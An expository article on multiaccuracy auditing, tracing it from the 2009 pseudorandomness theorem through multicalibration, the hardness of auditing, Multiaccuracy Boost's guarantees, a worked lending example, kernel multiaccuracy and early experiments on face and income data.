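# Multiaccuracy auditing: correcting a strong predictor with a small auditor model

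## A strong predictor, a small auditor and where the idea came from (2009–2018)

Multiaccuracy auditing is a method that finds and corrects systematic errors in a predictive model without retraining the model or looking inside it. A small learning algorithm, the auditor, takes a sample of cases with known outcomes and searches for kinds of input on which the model's predictions tend to be too high or too low. If it finds any, a simple correction adjusts the predictions for those inputs, and the search repeats. The method grew out of complexity theory and research on algorithmic fairness. It is also an example, backed by proofs, of a weak checker improving a much stronger model.

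In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) describe a client who needs the method because they buy predictions as a service, for example from a commercial image-recognition system. The provider may have little reason to retrain the model for one unhappy client, and the client can't retrain it because they can only send inputs and read the answers. But the client does have a small set of labelled cases. In two of the paper's experiments, these sets contained 855 face photographs and the records of 3,017 people, while the face model had learned from more than 200,000 images. The method assumes that finding where a good model goes wrong takes much less data than building one.

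### The terms, with a lender as the example

Suppose a lender buys repayment forecasts. The predictor f gives each input x (here an applicant's file) a probability f(x) that the label y is 1, meaning that the applicant repays, rather than 0. The predictor before any correction is f0. The residual is the label minus the prediction, y − f(x). An applicant with a forecast of 0.7 who repays leaves a residual of 0.3, and one who defaults leaves −0.7. A single residual is almost no evidence of a flaw in the predictor, because even a perfect forecast of 0.7 leaves one of these two values. But if the residuals average 0.2 over some recognizable set of applicants, the predictor underestimates their chance of repaying, on average.

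A group is a set of cases, such as self-employed applicants under thirty, represented by a function c(x) that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside. More generally, a test is any function c(x) with values between −1 and 1, so membership can be partial. The test class C is the set of tests the auditor can search, for instance every group defined by four yes-or-no facts about an applicant. The audit sample is the set of labelled cases used to train the auditor.

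A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every c in C,

|E[c(x) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α

where E is the average over the population and α is the tolerance. Suppose the young self-employed make up 10% of applicants, 80% of them repay, and their average forecast is 0.6. The average residual inside the group is 0.2, but the group is a tenth of the population, so the quantity in the formula is only 0.02. That breaks multiaccuracy at α = 0.01 and passes comfortably at α = 0.05. So α limits bias multiplied by group size, and a small group can fare badly under a tolerance that sounds strict. A client who wants a bias of at most β in every group that holds at least a share γ of the population has to set α = βγ.

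Calibration is an older requirement that among inputs with the prediction v, a fraction v should have label 1. For example, 70% of the applicants with a forecast of 0.7 should repay. Multiaccuracy does not guarantee this. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) give the counterexample of a group in which everyone has an even chance, but the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average forecast for the group is exactly right, although each individual forecast is off by 0.5. This predictor is not calibrated, because only half of the people with a forecast of 1 repay.

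But calibration can also miss errors within a group. If half of a group will certainly repay and half will certainly default, a forecast of 1/2 for everyone is perfectly calibrated on that group. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in C, so this forecast fails if C includes the certain repayers as a separate group. It would then fail multiaccuracy too. Calibrated multiaccuracy is between multiaccuracy and multicalibration in strength, and requires multiaccuracy plus calibration over the whole population.

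Post-processing means changing a model's outputs without retraining it or examining its internals, as when a lender adds 0.2 to every forecast for the young self-employed. A certificate is a statement at the end of an audit that a particular auditor found no violation above α on a particular distribution of inputs.

### A theorem about imitation

The oldest version of this idea comes from pseudorandomness, the part of complexity theory that studies when an observer with limited computing power cannot tell a simple object from a complicated or random one. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a general result of this kind in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*. Trevisan and colleagues had circulated a first version in November 2008.

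Take any target function g with values between 0 and 1, any class C of tests, and any tolerance ε. Then there is a function f, also with values between 0 and 1, such that for every c in C

|E[c(x) · g(x)] − E[c(x) · f(x)]| ≤ ε

and f is a simple combination of tests from C. "Simple" has a precise meaning here. One can build f from a limited number of tests by adding, multiplying, scaling and thresholding, and that number depends on ε alone. It doesn't matter how many inputs there are or how wild g is.

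Now collect the two averages into one, E[c(x) · (g(x) − f(x))], and read g as the truth and f as a predictor. What comes out is the definition of multiaccuracy. The match is exact, as Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, point out, even though the 2009 theorem came years before anyone used the word. (A later generalization, outcome indistinguishability, requires that no test in a given class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at the predicted probabilities.)

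Trevisan and colleagues wanted the theorem because it yields three known results from different fields. The easiest to picture is a lemma of Frieze and Kannan about graphs. Let each input be a pair of vertices, let g be 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise, and let each test pick out all the pairs that run between two separate sets of vertices. The theorem then implies that a table of edge weights, built from a modest number of such tests, can estimate the number of edges between any two separate sets to within a small fraction of all possible pairs. This works for a graph of any size, but the table may not help predict whether two particular vertices share an edge.

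In general, predictions can be indistinguishable from g and still be inaccurate. Suppose g is set by one coin toss for each of a huge number of inputs. The constant prediction 1/2 will pass every test in any class of reasonable size, up to small accidents of chance, yet it is off by 1/2 on every input. The theorem does guarantee that no test in C can separate the inputs where f is too high from those where it is too low. There is also a limited guarantee on accuracy. When g takes only two values, no test in C can approximate g with less than half of f's average error, give or take a term of order ε.

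The imitation f generally has to be more complex than the tests it passes. To show this, Trevisan and colleagues pick a function g that a circuit moderately larger than size s computes exactly, but with which no circuit of size s has a correlation above 0.1. Any f of size s then fails badly when g itself is used as the test, because g's correlation with itself is 1. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended this limit to multiaccuracy and ruled out, in general, small predictors that pass the tests of much larger auditors.

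Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, partly overcame this obstacle. They let the size limit on the tests vary with the target function, below a fixed ceiling, and obtain imitations that even polynomially larger tests cannot tell apart from the target. The older result matters more for the lender, because a predictor that passes a small auditor's check may still fail a somewhat larger one's.

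### Why the corrections have to stop

Trevisan and colleagues give two proofs. The first applies the min-max theorem to a game between a player who picks predictors and a player who picks tests, and needs on the order of (1/ε⁴) · log²(1/ε) ingredients. The second builds f one correction at a time, as in boosting (a machine-learning technique that combines many weak rules into a strong one), and needs only about 1/ε². This second proof became an auditing method, and it is short enough to give in full.

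Suppose the auditor returns a function h, with values between −1 and 1, such that the average of h(x) · (y − f(x)) is at least α. (If the average is −α or lower, we use −h.) We then replace f(x) with f(x) + αh(x) and clip the result to between 0 and 1. How much does the squared error change?

Leave the clipping aside for a moment. On a single input, the old squared error minus the new one is

(y − f)² − (y − f − αh)² = 2αh(y − f) − α²h²

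Averaged over the population, the first term on the right is at least 2α · α = 2α², because of what the auditor found. The second term subtracts at most α², because h² is never above 1. So the squared error falls by at least α². Clipping cannot increase the error, because the label is 0 or 1, and moving a prediction of 1.04 back to 1 brings it closer to both.

The average squared error starts at 1 or less, can't go below 0, and falls by at least α² each round. So any auditor can find nothing more to correct after at most 1/α² rounds, which is 400 for α = 0.05.

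A good starting model needs far fewer rounds of correction than the worst case. No predictor can remove the randomness in the labels, so corrections make progress only by reducing the average squared distance between f and p\*, where p\*(x) is the true probability that y is 1 given x. The same calculation with p\* in place of y shows that the number of rounds is at most the initial squared distance divided by α². If f0 is typically off by 0.1, the squared distance is 0.01, and at α = 0.05 the corrections stop after at most four rounds.

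The argument assumes little. The predictor can be a neural network, a committee of experts or a table of random numbers, and h need not belong to C. The only real condition is that h correlate with the residual in the population, not just in the audit sample, because an h that fits only noise comes with no guarantee.

The 2009 and 2017 papers handle clipping differently. Without clipping, 400 steps of size 0.05 could push a prediction as far as 20. Trevisan and colleagues keep the raw running sum and clip only the value that f reports. When the raw sum is far outside the range, a later correction may not change the reported value until the sum returns to the range. They therefore add a measure of the overflow to the squared error and prove that the total still falls by ε² at each step. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues clip after every round, as above, which makes the bookkeeping trivial.

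### From pseudorandomness to fairness

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set out to address a lender's neglect of differences within a disadvantaged community. Suppose the community's members are, on average, unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm that maximizes the lender's returns may focus on distinguishing among everyone else, where there is more money to make, and give the whole community one low score. Because that score matches the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated there, but the lender still turns away every member who would have repaid.

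The solution is to protect every group that some computation in C could have identified from the data in advance. These groups may overlap, and they need not be defined by race, sex or any other sensitive attribute. Accuracy on every conceivable subgroup would also solve the problem, but it can't be achieved from a small sample because it amounts to knowing p\* for each person. It would also be a strange thing to demand, since a critic can always pick out, after the fact, the people who did better than predicted, and many of them were simply lucky.

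Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration for this purpose, along with a weaker preliminary condition that they called accuracy in expectation on every group and that later papers call multiaccuracy. They credit the algorithm for the weaker condition to the 2009 paper. It starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone and goes through the groups in turn. If a group's average outcome and average prediction differ by more than about α, it shifts every prediction in the group by the difference and clips the results to [0, 1]. Here α bounds the bias within each group regardless of the group's size, so the number of updates also depends on the share γ of the smallest group and is of order 1/(α²γ).

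Multicalibration needs much more data than multiaccuracy. To check multiaccuracy, the auditor needs the average outcome of each group in a fixed list, so it can use one sample for the whole run. To check multicalibration, it needs the average outcome among members of a group who currently have the prediction v, and that set changes with every correction. Reusing a sample for checks that depend on earlier results risks overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much the results can reveal about individual cases in the sample. Even so, their bound on the sample size grows from roughly log|C|/(α²γ) for multiaccuracy to log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) for multicalibration, which is a factor of ten thousand when α and γ are both 0.1 and constants are left out.

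They also prove that post-processing can turn any existing predictor into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is worse by less than 6α, and that where post-processing changes the predictions a lot, the change is an improvement. Fairness conditions that equalize error rates between groups, by contrast, can conflict with accuracy. However, their guarantee covers only bias introduced during learning. If the labels reflect past discrimination, p\* reflects it too, and a multicalibrated predictor will reproduce it.

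### How hard the auditor's search is

Everything so far assumes that the auditor finds a violation whenever there is one. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), working independently, studied what this requires in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their opening example shows why checking a few obvious groups is not enough. A population is split evenly and independently by race (black or white) and by sex, and a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of men, half of women, half of black people and half of white people, so it looks fair on each attribute alone, but it accepts no black women.

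The obvious remedy is to search all combinations, which leads to an old problem from learning theory called weak agnostic learning. Whenever some function in C is clearly correlated with the labels, a weak agnostic learner for C returns a function that is at least somewhat correlated with them. For example, if some function in C agrees with the labels 55% of the time, the learner might return a function that agrees 51% of the time. "Agnostic" means that we don't assume any function in C fits the labels well.

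Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing (finding unfair groups) and weak agnostic learning (finding weakly predictive rules) are the same task, up to small losses in the parameters. They consider two fairness conditions for yes-or-no classifiers, equal acceptance rates and equal false-positive rates. For acceptance rates, suppose we treat the decisions of a classifier that accepts half of the population as labels to predict. If some group has an unusual acceptance rate, membership in that group predicts the decisions better than a coin toss. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + γ, either the set it picks out or that set's complement has an acceptance rate far enough from the average to count as a violation of at least γ/2.

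A multiaccuracy auditor that never misses a clear violation is also a weak agnostic learner. To see why, suppose it audits the constant predictor f(x) = 1/2. Every residual is then +1/2 or −1/2 depending on the label, so a function correlates with the residuals exactly when it correlates with the labels.

This makes auditing hard in the worst case, because agnostic learning is hard even for very simple classes. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, Kearns and colleagues conclude that for groups defined by conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes, or by a weighted sum of attributes crossing a threshold, there are distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm solves the auditing problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for multicalibration. They find that, under cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in general grow at least like |C|^t for some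 constant t > 0, which rules out something like log|C|. Casacuberta and colleagues later showed that a weak agnostic learner is enough to build a multiaccurate predictor, but that no post-processing can recover a weak learner from some multiaccurate predictors. The difficulty is in searching for violations, and the finished predictor need not contain a solution to that search problem.

With 100 yes-or-no attributes, about 63 million groups fix the values of exactly four of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,300 labelled cases are enough to estimate the quantity in the definition of multiaccuracy for all of these groups at once, to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. That tolerance is coarse, since the quantity can't exceed 0.1 for any group with less than a tenth of the population, and halving it to 0.05 takes about four times as many cases. Still, a client with a few thousand records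 has roughly enough data for the 0.1 tolerance, and a computer can check 63 million groups. If groups can instead require any subset of the 100 attributes, there are 2^100 of them, or about 10^30. The data requirement grows only a few times larger, but checking the groups one by one becomes infeasible, and the hardness results mean that no cleverer method is guaranteed to work on every distribution.

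In practice, people routinely use logistic regression, boosting or neural networks to learn classes that are hard to learn in the worst case, because real data are rarely the worst case. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and learning are equivalent on each distribution, so a heuristic that learns well on a given dataset also audits well on it. Anyone can check a group the auditor reports by computing one average on fresh data. An audit that finds no group is harder to interpret, because the heuristic may have missed one that exists.

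Kim and colleagues made the auditor part of the definition, which is more practical than requiring that no test in C reveal a bias. They fix a learning algorithm and train it on the residuals of the audit sample. The predictor passes if the function the algorithm returns has an average product with the residual of at most α. Any learning algorithm can be used, and they chose ridge regression and shallow decision trees for the experiments with their correction procedure, Multiaccuracy Boost.

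## How Multiaccuracy Boost finds and corrects errors (2018–2019)

Multiaccuracy Boost takes a predictor f0, an auditor whose functions have values between −1 and 1, a tolerance α and a supply of labelled cases. It returns a corrected predictor made up of f0 and one small function for each round of correction. Kim and colleagues adapted it from the 2009 and 2017 procedures, changing it to correct predictions by multiplying instead of adding, and to search for errors separately among inputs with high and with low initial predictions.

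### One round, step by step

Before the first round, the algorithm splits the inputs into X₀, where f0(x) is at most 1/2, and X₁, where it is above 1/2. Placing an input takes one query to f0, and the split stays fixed even if later corrections move a prediction across 1/2.

1. Draw a fresh batch of labelled cases and compute the current predictor's residual, y − f(x), for each.
2. Train the auditor three times: on all the residuals, on the residuals with everything outside X₀ set to zero, and on the residuals with everything outside X₁ set to zero.
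3. For each of the three resulting functions h, average h(x) · (y − f(x)) over the batch, and keep the function with the largest average.
4. If that average is at most α, stop and return the current predictor.
5. Otherwise, multiply the odds of every prediction in the part that h came from by e^(ηh(x)), where η is the step size, and start the next round.

The odds of a prediction f are f/(1 − f), so a prediction of 0.3 has odds of 3/7. If h(x) = 1 and η = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of 1.65 and the prediction rises to 0.41. The same step moves a prediction of 0.99 only to 0.994. Odds can't become negative, so predictions stay between 0 and 1 without the clipping that complicated the earlier proofs. But a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 never moves, however wrong it is. A client can avoid this by first replacing such predictions with values like 0.001 and 0.999.

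Because multiplying odds adds to their logarithm, the log-odds of the final prediction are the log-odds of f0(x) plus η times the sum of the small functions that apply to x. To score a new applicant, the client queries f0 once, checks whether the result is above or below 1/2, and evaluates the small functions that apply.

This is close to boosting, but ordinary boosting learns the whole task from its own data. Here, f0 already contains most of the knowledge and the audit sample is small, so the added functions have to be simple. An auditor that is too flexible fits noise in the sample, so Kim and colleagues advise limiting both its flexibility and the number of rounds.

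### Why the algorithm splits the inputs

Plain multiaccuracy allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. In the 2017 counterexample, a predictor forecasts 1 for half of a group and 0 for the other half, though each member has an even chance. When the audit splits the group into high and low forecasts, the residuals average −0.5 for the high ones and +0.5 for the low ones, so the predictor fails the audit unless the group is very small.

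The split enlarges the test class. For every test c in C, the audit also covers a version that equals c on the high side and 0 elsewhere, and a corresponding version for the low side. This is slightly more than plain multiaccuracy requires and much less than multicalibration, which checks each group at every level of the prediction. Kim and colleagues also argue that the split helps in practice, because a predictor may produce false positives for one reason and false negatives for another, and each reason may be simple enough for the auditor to learn from one side alone.

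A later analysis shows that splitting the inputs more finely would lead to multicalibration. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, study procedures that keep changing a predictor as long as some allowed change lowers the squared error by more than a small amount s. If the allowed changes add a multiple of a test to the current prediction, the procedure ends in a multiaccurate predictor. A violation of size v would permit a change that lowers the error by at least v², so once no change lowers it by more than s, no violation exceeds √s. If the procedure can also confine a change to inputs whose current prediction lies in a chosen interval, the final predictor is multicalibrated after rounding to finitely many values.

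Multiaccuracy Boost uses only two such intervals, based on the initial prediction. Two applicants with f0(x) = 0.4 stay in the same interval even if their corrected predictions are now 0.2 and 0.8. The split therefore prevents errors from cancelling between the two intervals but not within one.

### How many rounds, and how many labels

Theorem 2 bounds both quantities. (This numbering follows the 2018 version. The version that Kim and colleagues published in 2019 has the same results but swaps the numbers of Theorems 2 and 3.) The theorem uses cross-entropy loss to measure a predictor's quality. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual label. A forecast of 0.7 that an applicant will repay has a loss of 0.36 if they repay and 1.20 if they default.

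The theorem assumes that the auditor can find a function that correlates with the residual about as strongly as the best test in C. Under this assumption, with a step size of order α, the algorithm produces a multiaccurate predictor in O(ℓ(f0)/α²) rounds, where ℓ(f0) is the initial average loss.

The proof resembles the squared-error argument, with cross-entropy in place of squared error. Adding ηh(x) to the log-odds lowers the loss on an input by at least

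ηh(x) · (y − f(x)) − η²h(x)²

so the average loss falls by at least η times the violation, minus η². The algorithm sees only a sample, and the proof allows each estimated violation to be off by α/4. It therefore has the algorithm correct whenever the estimate is at least 3α/4, which means that the true violation is at least α/2. With η = α/4, each round lowers the loss by at least (α/4)(α/2 − α/4) = α²/16. Loss can't go below zero, so the algorithm stops after at most 16ℓ(f0)/α² rounds.

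For an initial loss of 0.5 and α = 0.05, the limit is 3,200 rounds. This can be lowered to 400 by using steps of size 2α and replacing η² in the argument with η²/8, which is valid because the curvature of the loss in the log-odds is at most 1/4. In practice the algorithm needed far fewer rounds, stopping after 7 and 5 on two sets of face photographs and after 50 on income records.

The theorem asks for a number of labels per round of order

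(d + log(1/δ))/α²

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and d measures how rich C is. For a finite class, d is the logarithm of the number of tests. Take the 63 million groups that fix four out of 100 yes-or-no attributes, with δ = 0.05 and α = 0.05. Leaving out constants, each round needs about 8,400 labels, and 400 rounds need more than three million. No client with a small audit sample has anything like that. Kim and colleagues use fresh batches to keep the proof simple, and suggest that a client with little data pool all of it and add noise to the auditor's measurements to limit overfitting.

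The factor for the number of rounds is unnecessary, because one labelled sample is enough for the whole run when the list of tests is fixed. This also holds for the split tests, because the split depends only on f0.

Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, reach the same total with a learner that instead builds its own predictor from labelled cases one at a time. After n cases, its average violation on every test in a finite list C is at most of order √(log|C|/n). Setting this equal to α gives a total of order log|C|/α², or about 7,200 labels in the example, and a lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Requiring calibration over the whole population adds a term of order 1/α^2.5 if the predictor may randomize its answers, and full multicalibration adds one of order 1/α³. At α = 0.05 these terms are about 1,800 and 8,000, ignoring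 constants and logarithmic factors. Multicalibration still needs the most labels, but the difference is much smaller than the 2017 bounds suggested.

### Fitting the slope of the loss

The number of rounds grows like 1/α² because correcting a small violation gains little. Kim and colleagues also describe a variant in which the auditor instead fits the slope of the cross-entropy loss, meaning how fast the loss would fall if the prediction rose. That slope is 1/f(x) when the label is 1 and −1/(1 − f(x)) when the label is 0.

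Suppose that two applicants both repay, but one had a forecast of 0.5 and the other had a forecast of 0.1. The first has a residual of 0.5 and a slope of 2, while the second has a residual of 0.9 and a slope of 10. The second mistake is less than twice as large as the first by residual but five times as large by slope, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. To keep a few extreme cases from controlling the fit entirely, Kim and colleagues smooth the target where its size exceeds 10.

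According to Proposition 4, the variant needs on the order of L · log(ℓ(f0)/α) rounds, where L limits the size of the fitted function relative to the loss. Each round multiplies the loss by at most e^(−1/(64L)), so halving α adds about 44L rounds, whereas under Theorem 2 the same change quadruples the total.

α now stands for the target level of the loss itself, so to reach it the corrected predictor has to be almost certain and almost always right. This can only happen if the features in the audit sample nearly determine the labels and a simple function can approximate the slope of the loss. If repayment is partly luck, the auditor eventually finds no good approximation, returns zero everywhere, and the run ends.

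The two face experiments used this variant with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. The income experiment fitted decision trees to the plain residual. The face experiments took 7 and 5 rounds, and the income experiment took 50. The theory would predict this gap, but the experiments also used different data and auditors, so it is weak evidence for the variant.

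### Corrections that do limited harm

A correction that helps one group might spoil the predictions for another. Theorem 3, the "do-no-harm" guarantee, limits this damage. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population, and let er(f) be the fraction of S that f puts on the wrong side of 1/2. Suppose that the auditor checks S for both over- and underprediction, and that α ≤ βγ. Then the corrected predictor f satisfies

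er(f) ≤ 3 · er(f0) + 4β

The proof depends on splitting S by whether the initial forecast is above 1/2. On the side above 1/2, suppose that a fraction τ of members default, so f0 is wrong about them, and the rest repay. The corrections do harm if they push repayers below 1/2, and each repayer pushed below has a residual of at least 1/2. Only defaulters can have negative residuals, which partly offset these positive ones, but defaulters make up only a fraction τ of this side and no residual is below −1. If a fraction r of this side consists of repayers pushed below 1/2, the average residual is therefore at least r/2 − τ.

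The final audit limits that average, so r can be at most 2τ plus a small term that depends on α. The corrected predictor may also still be wrong about the defaulters, which adds another τ, for a total of 3τ plus the small term. The same reasoning applies to the low side with the signs reversed, and the two small terms total at most 4β. Without the split, lowered predictions for repayers on one side could cancel raised predictions for defaulters on the other, and the audit would detect neither.

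This guarantee is weak. Suppose S is a tenth of the population, f0 is wrong about 2% of S, and the client chooses β = 0.01. Then α can be at most 0.001, which is very strict, and the theorem still permits an error rate of 10% on S. At α = 0.05, the smallest possible β is 0.5, and the bound exceeds 100%. In general, the bound rules nothing out once α reaches γ/4, or if f0 is already wrong about a third of the group. The bound is therefore more useful for tasks like classifying photographs, where a good model is nearly always right, than for predicting loan repayment. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and do not expect error rates to rise at all in practice.

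### When unbiased predictions are accurate

Multiaccuracy limits average errors over groups, but a client usually wants correct decisions about individuals. Proposition 1 gives conditions under which multiaccuracy leads to correct individual decisions.

Recode the labels as +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. Suppose that C contains a test c that is close to the recoded label inside the group S and close to 0 outside it, with an average distance of at most τ over the population. Then every multiaccurate predictor satisfies

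er(f) ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ

This follows from multiplying the residual by the recoded label. Repayers have positive residuals and defaulters have negative ones, so the product is always the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, and positive and negative errors can't cancel. If the recoded label were a test in C, multiaccuracy would directly limit the total absolute error in S. Using c instead changes the average by at most τ. Everyone whose prediction is on the wrong side of 1/2 contributes an absolute error of at least 1/2, which gives the factor of 2.

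The condition on c is strong. Suppose c is a simple rule that guesses +1 or −1 for each member of the group and is wrong about a fraction e of them. Each wrong guess is off by 2, so τ = 2eγ and the bound becomes 2α/γ + 4e. If the rule is wrong about 5% of the group, the proposition guarantees only that f is wrong about at most 20%, plus 2α/γ. The client would get a better guarantee by using the simple rule for that group instead of f.

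So Proposition 1 shows that a predictor that passes the audit can't be much worse than the auditor's best rule in any group where that rule is good. It doesn't show that the predictor is better than the auditor. The auditor can be inaccurate on applicants in general, as long as it can nearly predict the label where f0 fails. Where no test comes close to predicting the label, the proposition guarantees nothing about individual decisions, however small α is.

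### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people each have a forecast repayment probability of 0.3. In group A, with 800 people, 30% repay, so the forecast is right on average. In group B, with 200 people, 60% repay. The forecasts imply 60 repayers in B, but 120 people repay. The forecasts miss 60 repayers in a population of 1,000, so the violation on B is 0.06. This exceeds α = 0.05, so the predictor fails the audit.

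The simplest correction is to add the violation, 0.06, to every forecast in B, which raises them to 0.36. The average gap in B shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24, and the squared error over the whole population falls by

0.2 · (0.3² − 0.24²) = 0.00648

which is more than the 0.06² = 0.0036 that the general argument guarantees. The violation on B is now 0.2 · 0.24 = 0.048. This is below α, so the audit passes. But B's forecasts are still too low by 0.24, and because every one of them is still below 1/2, the predictor misclassifies 60% of the group, exactly as before.

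A violation is bias multiplied by the group's share of the population, so a predictor can pass with a bias of up to α/γ on a group of share γ. At α = 0.05, the limit is 0.1 for half the population, 0.25 for a fifth and 1 for a twentieth. In a population of 1,000, this allows a net error of up to 50 people in each group, whatever its size, so a predictor could forecast 0 for a group of 50 people who all repay and still pass.

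A client can respond by lowering α, but the number of labels needed grows like 1/α². The client can instead give small groups more weight in the audit sample. Kim and colleagues allow for audit data that overrepresent groups with a history of discrimination. If B made up half of the sample, the violation after the first step would be 0.12, and the corrections would continue until B's bias was at most 0.1.

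The step size also affects where the corrections end. With multiplicative steps of η = α/4 and a test that equals 1 on B, the forecasts for B rise to 0.352 over 19 rounds and stop just inside the tolerance. With η = 1, the value used in the income experiment, a single round raises them to 0.538. Both predictors get the same certificate, although the first has a bias of 0.25 in B and the second a bias of 0.06.

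The scale of the auditor's output also matters. A regression tree fitted to the residuals would return 0.3 on B, the average residual there, instead of 1. The average product is then 0.2 · 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.018, so the audit passes before making any correction. With such an auditor, the bias remaining in a group can be as large as √(α/γ), which is 0.5 for B. Theorem 2 excludes this case by assuming that the auditor does about as well as the best test in C. The client can meet that assumption in this example by rescaling the tree's output so that its largest value is 1.

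Suppose the client corrects B's forecast completely, to 0.6. The average forecast is then right in both groups, so both violations are zero. But B might consist of two halves of 100 people, one in which everyone repays and one in which only 20% do. The forecasts are too low by 0.4 in the first half and too high by 0.4 in the second. These errors add 0.032 to the squared error, while raising B's forecast from 0.3 to 0.6 reduced it by only 0.018.

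The predictor fails a single test that equals +1 on the first half and −1 on the second, because its violation of 0.08 exceeds α = 0.05. Calibration would not reveal the problem, because 60% of the people with a forecast of 0.6 do repay. The split would not reveal it either, because f0 gave everyone 0.3, so they are all on the same side. Adding the two halves to C as separate groups would not be enough, since each has a violation of only 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04.

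This test correctly predicts repayment for 90% of B, so it is the kind of locally competent rule that Proposition 1 requires. An auditor can learn it only if the audit sample contains a feature that distinguishes the two halves and the auditor is flexible enough to use that feature. Otherwise the errors remain, which Kim and colleagues identify as the method's main limit.

### Finding the most biased function with a formula

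Finding the worst test is trivial with two groups, but in general it is the hard part of an audit. One way to avoid the search is to choose a test class for which a formula gives the worst test. *Kernel Multiaccuracy* (Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called KMAcc.

The method starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel defines a space of functions, each a weighted combination of similarities to particular inputs, and gives each function a length. The test class consists of all functions with length at most 1. The most biased of these, which Long and colleagues call the witness function, is

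c\*(x) = θ · average over the audit sample of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · k(x, xᵢ)

where θ is a constant that makes the length equal to 1. To score a new applicant, we average the residuals of the audited applicants and give more weight to those who resemble the new one. If similar people repaid more often than their forecasts implied, the score is positive.

The proof uses the fact that, in this space, the value of a function c at x equals the inner product of c with the function k(·, x). The average of c(x) · (y − f(x)) is therefore the inner product of c with a single fixed vector, the average of the kernel functions weighted by the residuals. Among all vectors of length at most 1, the unit vector in the same direction as this fixed vector has the largest inner product with it, and that unit vector is c\*.

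This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the limit on length excludes the difficult tests. Smooth functions tend to be short in this sense, while a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a group may be very long or may not belong to the space. If representing a group takes a function of length R, an audit at tolerance α guarantees only that the violation on that group is at most Rα.

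KMAcc then makes one correction, replacing f(x) with f(x) + λc\*(x) and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. To choose λ, the client tries values between 0 and 1 on a separate set of labelled cases and takes the smallest that brings the violation for c\* down to α. Long and colleagues show that a correction of this form, with the best λ, changes the predictions less in mean square than any other that meets the tolerance for c\*.

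Long and colleagues state that for a linear kernel, where the tests are weighted sums of the features, a single step removes every violation. But by their general condition, this requires features that are uncorrelated and have the same mean square, so a client would have to transform most real data first. An ordinary least-squares fit to the residuals avoids this requirement, because subtracting the fit always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every feature used in it (before any clipping).

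For other kernels, one step corrects the violation on c\* but may leave violations on other tests. *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (2025) gives a similar result for ridge regression, where a single additive step is guaranteed to lower the largest violation in the sample but not to remove it.

On a synthetic problem with two interlocking crescents of points, a logistic regression classified 85% of cases correctly, and the witness function's values correlated at 0.83 with the regression's errors on test data. Long and colleagues then corrected four types of model on eight datasets from the US census. They compared KMAcc with MCBoost, a software version of Multiaccuracy Boost that checks each correction on separate validation data, and with LSBoost, which refits the predictor at each level of its own predictions. KMAcc achieved the smallest violations and met the target of 0.01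 in most experiments. Its corrected models ranked cases about as well as before or better.

Long and colleagues measured violations with KMAcc's own test class, which the other two methods are not designed to satisfy. They acknowledge this limitation, which means the comparison can't show which method would leave the least bias in the groups a client cares about. The neural networks in these experiments also had very small violations before any correction, so KMAcc had little to improve.

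## What the first experiments found (2018–2019)

Kim and colleagues tested Multiaccuracy Boost on two collections of face photographs, a set of income records and a set of health records with an invented disease. They trained each initial predictor themselves and never gave the auditor data on anyone's race or gender. The table gives error rates on test data, where an error is a prediction on the wrong side of 1/2. The last column gives the error rates for the alternative they compared with the correction. For faces, they retrained the last two layers of the network on the audit sample, and for the records, they trained a separate network for each group.

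| Test data | Group | Before | After correction | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a photographs | Women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a photographs | Men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| PPB photographs | Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| PPB photographs | Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Income records | Everyone | 19.3% | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| Income records | Black women | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
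| Health records | Everyone | 18.9% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Health records | Old women | 36.8% | 26.5% | 37.6% |

### Classifying faces as male or female

The face experiments imitate *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known audit of services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The services misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For the audit, Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type, and annotators labeled gender using the photograph, the person's name and titles such as "Ms". The gender labels allow only two categories, but within that limit they are unusually reliable.

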